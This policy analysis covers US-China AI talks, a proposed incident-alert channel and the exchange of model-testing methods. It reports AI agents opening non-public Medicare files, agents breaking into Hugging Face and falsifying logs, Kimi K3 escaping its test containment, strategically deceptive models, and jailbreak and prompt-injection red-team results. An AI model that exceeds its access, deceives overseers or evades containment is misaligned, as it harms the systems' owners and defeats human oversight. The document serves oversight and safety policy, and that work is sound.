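In China, many people read the same policy as an attempt to hold the country back. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, described the November rule as part of a policy of "technological containment" driven by domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. Other Chinese experts told the paper that Washington was politicising ordinary business in the name of national security. Some Chinese officials are similarly suspicious of warnings about AI. The Foreign Ministry dismissed calls by American technology leaders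 to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times.

This suspicion is understandable, because a limit on Chinese models could make the world safer and also protect an American lead. McGuire's long-term plan is meant to do both. American officials can make their motives more credible by starting with measures that do not weaken Chinese developers, such as incident notification, and by applying the same measures at home.

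For the early steps, it is better to keep the talks separate from chips, model copying and sanctions. Both governments gain from knowing about a runaway agent or a better test for biological misuse, so neither should need concessions on chips in return for sharing that information. A package deal makes more sense for measures that one side would otherwise refuse, such as a limit on training. If the two governments ever negotiate such a limit, they may have to discuss chips as well.

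### Whether the tracks can really stay apart

When Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng in New York in September, Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion. That shows the two sides can discuss AI without negotiating over chips. But the same delegations discussed trade, investment and AI over several hours, so the two sides kept the subjects separate without assigning different negotiators to each.

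A smaller test came in June, when the US Commerce Department published guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. According to Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026), lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction. China's Commerce Ministry told the United States to "correct its erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026), but the September talks still took place.

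The November rule was a harder test. The Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after the rule's release, on the day it took effect, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there. This is good evidence that a new chip restriction does not automatically stop the leaders from talking.

Xi's meeting with Trump is much weaker evidence that the AI dialogue is protected from the chip dispute. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing blame the new controls on divisions within the US administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. On her account, Xi may have met Trump partly because of the chip dispute, not because he considered it a separate matter. A working group on AI testing would give Xi much less chance to influence chip policy, so China might find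 it easier to cancel.

On 30 November, China announced export controls on certain legged robots and related technology, but it was also unclear whether this was retaliation. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited national security and the robots' military uses, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, calls the move tit-for-tat, mainly because the United States had restricted foreign-made robots in July. If China was retaliating, it answered one technology restriction with another and left the AI dialogue alone, at least in public. However, the November round of talks was still unconfirmed, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had been quietly cancelled or quietly held.

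Disputes can also weaken talks without stopping them. According to VOA, McGuire said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Officials who see each other as competitors may attend every meeting and still withhold anything useful.

The two governments could make the separation more durable by handling chip disputes in another forum. China's Commerce Ministry says it is willing to discuss export controls in bilateral dialogues set up for that purpose. If He Lifeng complains about data centres during a round on AI, Bessent could refer the complaint to those dialogues and continue with the agenda. Greer has described a similar idea for trade, in which the new Board of Trade would identify "non-sensitive" goods that the governments could treat separately when they take new trade measures. The two sides could also treat the AI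 dialogue separately by stating publicly that rounds will go ahead during trade disputes.

They may need such a promise soon. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce, which Trump and Xi extended in September, runs out on 10 January 2027. The deadline for data centres with Chinese customers is five weeks later. If officials hold a working round on AI between those dates, while both disputes are still open, it will test separate tracks better than the Shenzhen summit did.

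## Notifying each other of AI incidents

The incident channel would be the obvious first item for a working round in early 2027, because officials have announced little about it beyond its existence. When Bessent proposed a notification mechanism to He Lifeng on 20 September, China did not immediately say whether it accepted, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). In early October, after the White House had announced the channel, Bessent still said he planned to propose a notification process and thought China would agree, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). The presidents had probably agreed to have a channel and left the procedure to their officials.

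In November Bessent added that the two countries would use the channel to notify each other promptly of serious incidents involving their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert. Everything else about the channel is still a proposal.

### From a company's logs to the other government

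Suppose an AI agent run by an American company gets into a Chengdu hospital's booking system without permission. The company notices this in its logs, stops the agent and tells the US government. If officials decide that the incident meets the threshold for notifying China, a duty officer sends a short message to a Chinese office, which confirms receipt, alerts the hospital and replies with what it has found. Some weeks later, specialists from both countries review what happened and correct the procedure.

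Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expects the notification channel to need its own technical staff. Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson, both of the Brookings Institution, suggested to VOA which incidents the channel should cover. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that officials can clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, as Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

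| Stage | Announced so far | Proposed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| A company reports to its government | Nothing | Triolo: a duty on major companies in both countries |
| The government assesses the incident | Bessent: "serious" incidents that threaten national security | Triolo: an agent's unauthorised access; Chan: serious physical or economic harm |
| First message | Bessent: a prompt notice | Sun: contact points and incident classes; Elmgren and Koh: a standard template |
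| Reply | Nothing | Sun: emergency procedures; Sisson: leaders speak quickly if nuclear command is affected |
| Review | Nothing | Godek and Elmgren: joint consultation afterwards |

### Companies have to report first

The US government cannot warn China about an incident it does not know about. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that two bills that deal with this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In the September White House accord, companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to notify regulators or accept reporting deadlines.

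According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), the companies have since said that they will set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee will meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors may well uncover incidents, but the accord does not require anyone to report them to the government. The Super Intelligence Force is reviewing how the government receives such reports, but it is not a regulator, as Lee and Hedlin point out, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

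California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. China's general measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's cybersecurity measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Whoever runs the affected network |
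| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents involving frontier models | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |
| Who receives it | State authorities | State authorities | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

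GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* treats rapid reporting as a point of convergence between the two countries. They share the principle, but their rules collect different information because California requires the developer to report, while China requires the victim to do so. In the Chengdu case, the hospital might have to tell the Chinese authorities within hours. The American developer might have 15 days to tell California, if the incident counted under the state's rules, and nobody would have to tell the US federal government. China could therefore go two weeks without knowing who had attacked the hospital, even though the developer had that information in its logs.

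A Chinese developer whose agent breaks into an American network may likewise have no duty to report it under the cybersecurity measures, because its own network is unharmed. In *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, Delo's Slovenian version of their essay, Lee and Hedlin also note that many of China's best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

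Chinese developers would have incidents to report. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* recounts that the American company Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the closed environment meant to contain it during a cybersecurity test. But outsiders rarely hear of such cases from the companies. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60 percent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks from their products. This is weaker evidence about what Chinese companies tell their regulators, since they could report to them privately.

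Officials also need a way to check what a company tells them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a US agency the power to gather information about an incident and then order AI companies to improve their security. Without the power to gather information, American officials could only pass on a company's own account to China, and they would look dishonest if that account later proved wrong.

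Elmgren and Koh would still set up the channel now, because domestic reporting may take too long to mature and the channel will take time to negotiate. They are right as long as the two governments can also use it to ask each other questions. If a hospital in one country is attacked, its government can then ask the other to check with its companies, even if no company has reported anything.

### Which incidents to include

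Chan told VOA that he expects the two governments to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Sisson would cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. Elmgren and Koh take a middle position, including misuse by criminals or terrorists and the theft of a model by a third party, but leaving attacks clearly attributed to a government to other channels.

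A rule that covers only accidents would be hard to apply, because in the first hours nobody may know whether an event was an accident. If an American official had to find out before writing to China about the hospital, the message would arrive after Chinese officials had drawn their own conclusions. It would be better to base notification on what happened and list the cause as unknown. If evidence later suggests that a government was responsible, diplomats can take over.

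The two governments also have to keep politics out of the definition of an incident. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, according to Brown. If chatbot answers that threaten ideological stability counted as incidents, China might use the line to complain about speech, and American officials would stop taking its messages seriously. Elmgren and Koh avoid this by counting only dangers to human life or property that call for an urgent, large-scale response.

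That still leaves the threshold. One based on harm is easy to justify to both publics, but it comes into play only after damage has occurred. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* therefore recommends immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, in a few cases:

- an AI system has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has stolen a model's weights;
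- a developer has lost control of a model.

This would give the other country more time, but it would require governments to reveal more. The United States would be reluctant to tell China that thieves had the weights of its best model, since Chinese intelligence might want to find the weights too.

A third possibility is to notify when an incident crosses the border. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Officials can check whether an incident crossed the border more easily than they can check an estimate of harm, and the affected country has an interest in knowing. But the trigger would cover trivial intrusions and miss a runaway agent that had not yet reached the other country.

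Bessent's phrase "each country's models" raises a different problem. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American bank. The model's developer would have no logs of the attack and might learn of it from the news. Sometimes the other country is the first to learn of an incident. According to Brown, Bessent described a case in which Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, so an American company could have noticed a Chinese leak. Whichever government learns of an incident should therefore notify the other, wherever the model came from.

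### Two cases from 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July.

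*Incident reporting*, a draft scheme for notification between governments, is unusually precise about what to report and when. A government would have 48 hours to report any AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

The Hugging Face attack might qualify because of the cost of investigating it and repairing the damage. The Medicare case is harder to classify because opening files injures nobody and the cost is difficult to estimate. Officials would have to argue about whether the portal was critical infrastructure and how serious the breach was. The draft's deadline is a bigger problem because it is counted from the incident itself. The table compares it with two deadlines counted from when the company learns what happened. The Medicare dates are ranges because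 OpenAI could have learned of the breach on any day in August.

| Deadline | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours after the event | 20 June | 15 July, counting from the end of the attack |
| 72 hours after the company learns | 4 August to 3 September | 23 July |
| 15 days after the company learns | 16 August to 15 September | 4 August |

In both cases the 48 hours would have run out before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. It is fairer to count the deadline from when the company learns of its agents' involvement. A 72-hour deadline counted this way would still have required OpenAI to notify Australia sooner, whichever day in August it found out. A 15-day deadline would have done so only if OpenAI found out before 26 August.

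No reporting deadline would have prevented most of the Medicare delay, however, because at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. To detect breaches sooner, companies have to monitor their agents better, and governments may have to require them to check their logs within a set time.

SB 53 might not have applied to either case, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That provision might cover the Hugging Face agents, which falsified logs, but probably not the agent that opened the Medicare files.

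Neither attack was on a Chinese system. Under a strict border rule, the United States would have had to notify Australia about the Medicare attack but would not have had to notify China about either one. Yet China had reason to want to know about the Hugging Face attack, because Chinese developers distribute their models there and might have worried that the agents had altered them. A better rule would require notice if an incident could spread to the other country or affect its people. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* includes a similar check for incidents whose harm is too small to qualify by itself.

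A workable first rule might require each government to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system had done one of the following:

- entered a computer system in the other country without permission and reached non-public data or controls;
- escaped its operator's control in a way that could affect the other country;
- caused, or come close to causing, deaths or the loss of an essential service there.

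If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the breach would have met the first condition. The Hugging Face attack would have met the second. China would have heard about it by 21 July if OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it identified its agents. The rule would still cover some minor intrusions, which the governments could report in a weekly list instead of an urgent message.

### The message and the person who answers it

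The first message should be short enough to send before the sender understands the incident. In the Chengdu case, it might read: *An AI agent run by an American company entered a hospital booking system in Chengdu at 02:10 Beijing time today. The company stopped it at 03:30. The US government did not order this. We do not know whether the agent changed any records. Please check the system and call us back.*

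The sentence about the government's role is the most important and the easiest to fake, since a government that had ordered the attack would write the same thing. The sender can make it more believable by giving details the other side can check. If the hospital's own records show that the activity stopped at 03:30, Chinese officials have some reason to trust the rest of the message. The sender can leave out the model's internal workings, the company's customers and, at first, the company's name.

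Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so messages sent during one office's working day would reach the other at night. CAISI would struggle to staff a desk around the clock. Its annual budget is $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lee and Hedlin. The State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre for nuclear notifications, which could also receive messages about AI incidents and telephone a CAISI specialist at home. China could use its national computer emergency team in the same way, with the Cyberspace Administration supplying the specialist. No single agency in either country is clearly responsible for AI risk, as Asia Society notes, so the duty officers on both sides would need a written list of whom to call, including the presidents' offices for anything that affects nuclear command.

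Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A company will be less willing to report if its secrets might reach a Chinese competitor, and Chinese officials will hold back if they expect their messages to leak to the American press. The two governments could agree that the recipient may warn the affected hospital or bank but must ask before sharing anything more widely. A message that reveals an unpatched software flaw would also have to follow whatever rules they adopt for disclosing such flaws.

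They should also agree in writing that sending a notice is not an admission of fault. Officials could then more easily send one early, before they can judge who was to blame. The agreement would not stop the hospital from suing the company, so American officials would probably want to keep the company's report confidential for a time.

Elmgren and Koh would make the channel entirely voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. That makes agreement easier but also lets either side ignore a message. The governments could keep notification voluntary but promise to confirm receipt of every message within an hour, since a confirmation reveals no sensitive information.

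### What nuclear notification can teach

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, neither government had to establish the cause before notifying the other. Either side could also ask the other about an incident it did not understand. Both provisions would suit a channel for reporting AI incidents.

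The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and exchange mostly routine messages in set formats, such as notices of planned missile launches. This regular use keeps them familiar with the equipment when they need to send an urgent message. An AI channel would need similar routine traffic. Before the May summit, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorsed Chan's call for sharing "limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents". Sharing this information could provide some of that traffic.

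The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union admitted only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Countries that join must promptly warn countries at risk from a radioactive release, say when and where it happened, and add information as they learn more. They must also keep a contact point available at all times. The United States and China are both parties, so each has already accepted a duty to report such accidents to other countries, even when doing so is embarrassing.

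The comparison with nuclear accidents fails mainly on detection. Governments know where their reactors are, and neighbouring countries can detect a large release of radiation. An AI agent can run on rented servers in several countries, and its victim may never notice it or work out where it came from. Suppose reporting an incident honestly does a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment, while hiding it does 10 units of harm if the other side finds out. Honesty is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. The chance is far higher than that after a large reactor accident, but it may not reach 20 percent after a quiet intrusion by an AI agent.

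The 1971 agreement also dealt with weapons under military command, so a general could find out whether one was missing. No official has a similar inventory of AI agents, and open-weight models make such an inventory impossible because anyone can run a copy without telling the developer. A nuclear treaty can therefore show governments how to word messages and run an office, but it is a poor guide to how many incidents they will hear about.

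### False alarms, silence and accusations

A low threshold can produce many false alarms even if the screening is good. Suppose officials examine 200 suspicious events a year, of which 2 are serious. Their screening catches 90 percent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average, they will send 1.8 correct notices and 9.9 mistaken ones a year, so fewer than one notice in six will concern a serious incident. The recipients may begin to dismiss every notice.

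A quick second check can make notices much more reliable. If a specialist can rule out nine out of ten mistaken notices within a few hours without dismissing a real one, about two thirds of the remaining notices will be correct. For the most dangerous incidents, a few hours may be too long to wait, so the sender could send a notice immediately, mark it as unconfirmed, and withdraw it later if it proves mistaken. Withdrawals should be routine and carry no blame, or officials will wait until they are certain before sending a notice.

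An unanswered message is dangerous because the sender cannot tell why there was no reply. China's military did not take the American defence secretary's call during the 2023 balloon incident, and a Chinese office might similarly leave a message about an AI incident unanswered because its officials were angry or because nobody had authority to reply. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could be an easily achievable confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without restricting capabilities. But he questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. They should at least agree on a second route, such as the embassies, for messages not confirmed within an hour.

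Officials could also use the line to make accusations. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and an official might file each new case as an incident. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had a similar problem in October 2016, when the Obama administration used a line through them to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The centres survived, but they had almost three decades of routine work behind them, which a new AI channel would lack. Elmgren and Koh rightly exclude attribution and intelligence exchange from the channel, and the duty officers could return any accusation and ask for it to be sent through the embassy.

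Officials can test most of this before a real incident. Each side could send a test message once a month at an unannounced hour and record how long the other takes to confirm it. Twice a year they could rehearse a case such as the Medicare breach, with the portal moved to the other country and a company taking part. Quick answers during a trade dispute would be good evidence that the office works. It is harder to establish whether the governments tell each other about real incidents. The best sign would be a notice that arrived before the affected country had found the intrusion itself, which a review could confirm by comparing the time of the notice with the victim's records.

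## Exchanging methods for testing models

Testing can reveal a model's weakness before something goes wrong, while an incident notice goes out only afterward. Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange testing practices, but he did not say which ones. Sharing a list of risks to test for is harmless, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous no matter who has it.

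### How a test works

Testers begin with a threat model, a short description of who might do harm and how an AI model would help them. If the threat is a criminal breaking into computers through the Chrome browser, testers need tasks that resemble what the criminal would do. ExploitBench, a set of tasks from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

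Testers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's full ability, for example by giving it clearer instructions, better tools, more time or more attempts. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of its attempts, it has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A team that allows one attempt and a team that allows ten could therefore report very different scores for the same model. The higher score is usually the better guide to the danger, because a criminal can also try ten times.

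Scoring is easy when a program can do it. ExploitBench checks for 16 signs of progress, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. Written answers are harder to score because a person or another AI model has to judge them.

A human baseline helps testers decide whether a score is alarming. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent, according to a CNAS study that the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated in September. That comparison means much more if the people were virologists than if they were students. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, describes a more direct method, the wet-lab proxy study. Researchers of varying skill perform harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments in a secure laboratory, and testers measure whether they are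 faster or more accurate with an AI model's help than with the published literature alone.

Before seeing any results, testers should agree on a decision rule, such as "if the model beats the average expert, the developer must add safeguards before release". Otherwise it is tempting to explain away the score.

A fixed set of tasks can miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find, so testers also use red-teaming. CAISI used both methods on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to test whether attackers could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its emails and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI then ran a program that kept searching for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as American closed models.

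### What to share and what to keep

The table orders what two rivals could exchange, roughly from the least to the most sensitive.

| Item | What the receiver gains | What the giver reveals | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | A view of which dangers the other side takes seriously | Priorities, mostly public already | None |
| Test design and scoring | The ability to repeat a test and interpret its score | The skill of its testers and what they overlook | Little, without the dangerous tasks |
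| Results on public models | A check on its own results | How fast and how well it tests | Some, since they show which model is easiest to misuse |
| Results on its own unreleased models | Warning of what is coming | Capabilities, weaknesses and release plans | Some, if they leak |
| Hazardous tasks and working attacks | The ability to test for exactly the same danger | Dangerous knowledge and offensive methods | A great deal |
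| Joint tests | Results that both sides have seen produced | Its testers' working habits, plus anything the test uses | Depends on the tasks |

Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how they run tests but not what the tests contain. Officials could discuss, for example, how to organise a red team or when to use AI models in place of human experts. They would withhold the exact methods that make models misbehave and the precise biological or chemical knowledge that would make a model unsafe.

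The line between what to share and what to withhold is sensible, but it is hard to apply to the effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. This effort can account for much of the difference between two teams' scores, so an exchange that leaves it out may not explain much of that difference. The two sides could share everything, including full prompts, for harmless tasks such as mathematics problems. For dangerous tasks, they could share only the settings, such as the number of attempts and the tools available.

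Open-weight models are the natural choice for exchanging test results. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can inspect and evaluate them, so neither country has to trust the other's account. Testers can also keep their questions secret. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. With a closed model, the questions usually pass through the developer's computers, and Chinese testers cannot access some of the strongest American models at all.

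Allies have gone further by testing a model together before its release. In December 2024 the American and British safety institutes published a joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyber, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Rivals would gain less from sharing results on unreleased models, because the receiver could not check them and the giver might exaggerate a model's strength to impress or understate it to reassure. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If that work succeeds, a government might one day run secret test questions on a rival's closed model without either side seeing the other's material.

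Joint tests are last in the table because they can reveal everything listed above them. But a joint test on school mathematics would reveal very little, so the two countries could try one as soon as they had compared test designs.

### American tests and the dispute over them

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency will run the secret benchmarks under the June 2026 executive order. The agency's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other security officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Developers can ask whether a model qualifies before they offer the government up to 30 days of early access. Agencies had until 1 August to design this framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the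 order disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury among the agencies given work under the order, so Bessent's department has some part in both the American testing system and the talks. He could offer China little from the secret benchmarks, but CAISI's work outside them is easier to share. Edwards reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none so that it can measure what a model can do.

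CAISI has also published tests of Chinese models since September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December and on DeepSeek V4 Pro the following May (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The Kimi K3 figures in the table are from TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

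| Model and date of report | Capability | Safeguards and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, Sept 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round refusals), against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
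| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | Report covers capability and cost |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build an exploit |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench; ran code of its choice on none of 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the strongest models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations |

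CAISI calculated the eight-month gap by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

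DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its list before seeing the results, which is a good defence against the charge that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. But one of the tests, PortBench, is secret, so DeepSeek cannot check it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI's results show a widening one.

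Commerce Secretary Lutnick made that suspicion plausible when he announced the first DeepSeek evaluation by saying that it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Politics may also have affected the timing. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

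Detailed Chinese criticism of CAISI's methods is hard to find. Chinese critics have mostly attacked the motives behind American assessments. When *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the CNAS study, its editors wrote that the supposed security threats were ultimately a way of lobbying for action to suppress China. The study came from a think tank, but it recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, which would probably be CAISI's job.

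Chinese testers could make more technical objections. Besides keeping some tests secret, CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on American closed models when it measured their capabilities, so those scores are for versions that ordinary users cannot get. It also ran the Chinese models on its own servers, where they may behave differently from the developers' online services. CAISI discloses both choices, and a technical meeting would be a good place to debate them.

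### Chinese tests

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or release.

That month, the laboratory used the framework to test 18 language models in seven areas of risk. Knight and Singer report that it found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several would deceive people strategically. According to the laboratory, none crossed a red line. These results are too old to show how dangerous the models of late 2026 are, but the method is still useful. American testers can read the laboratory's thresholds, while Chinese testers cannot see those in the secret American benchmarks. But the framework is not law,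 so it does not show what Chinese regulators would do about a dangerous model.

Chinese authorities have also taken an interest in open-weight models. According to Loke and Casper, the Cyberspace Administration urged developers of such models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a leading think tank with government ties tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

Knight and Singer think China still lacks the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks as well as the United States does. Its regulators long concentrated on "content security", which means keeping models from producing politically unwelcome answers. If this gap remains, the United States would at first share more testing methods than it received, but it would learn more about what Chinese developers check before they publish a model that Americans then download.

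### What happened when allies compared results

The best evidence on how an exchange would work comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which excludes China. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the change of name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025.

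In the network's pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers each ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for school mathematics and reading comprehension. The reading comprehension score combines how complete and accurate the answers are.

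| Team | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The teams shared their code and logs to find out why the mathematics scores differed. They had used different programs to pick the answer out of the model's text, and had set different limits on how much it could write. If a model runs out of space before it states its answer, the program marks it wrong even if the reasoning was right. In reading, the American team's score was more than 9 points higher than the British team's because it had chosen to ask the model to reason step by step and to spend longer improving the instructions.

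A second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Reviewers judged answers differently even within one language, so Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* stresses the need to standardise criteria beforehand.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, the largest so far. Testers from eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States did not, although the testers used some of CAISI's code. In the part on fraud and leaks of private data, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin. The larger, closed model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight one in 14 to 35 percent.

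These scores were uncertain in ways that matter to anyone who compares results across borders:

- **AI judges.** The two AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 percent of tasks. They were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter.
- **Incompetence that looks like safety.** Both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because they were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.
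- **Broken tests.** One hacking puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. On one benchmark, 40 percent of one model's failures showed signs of a fault in the test environment, as did 13 percent of the other's.
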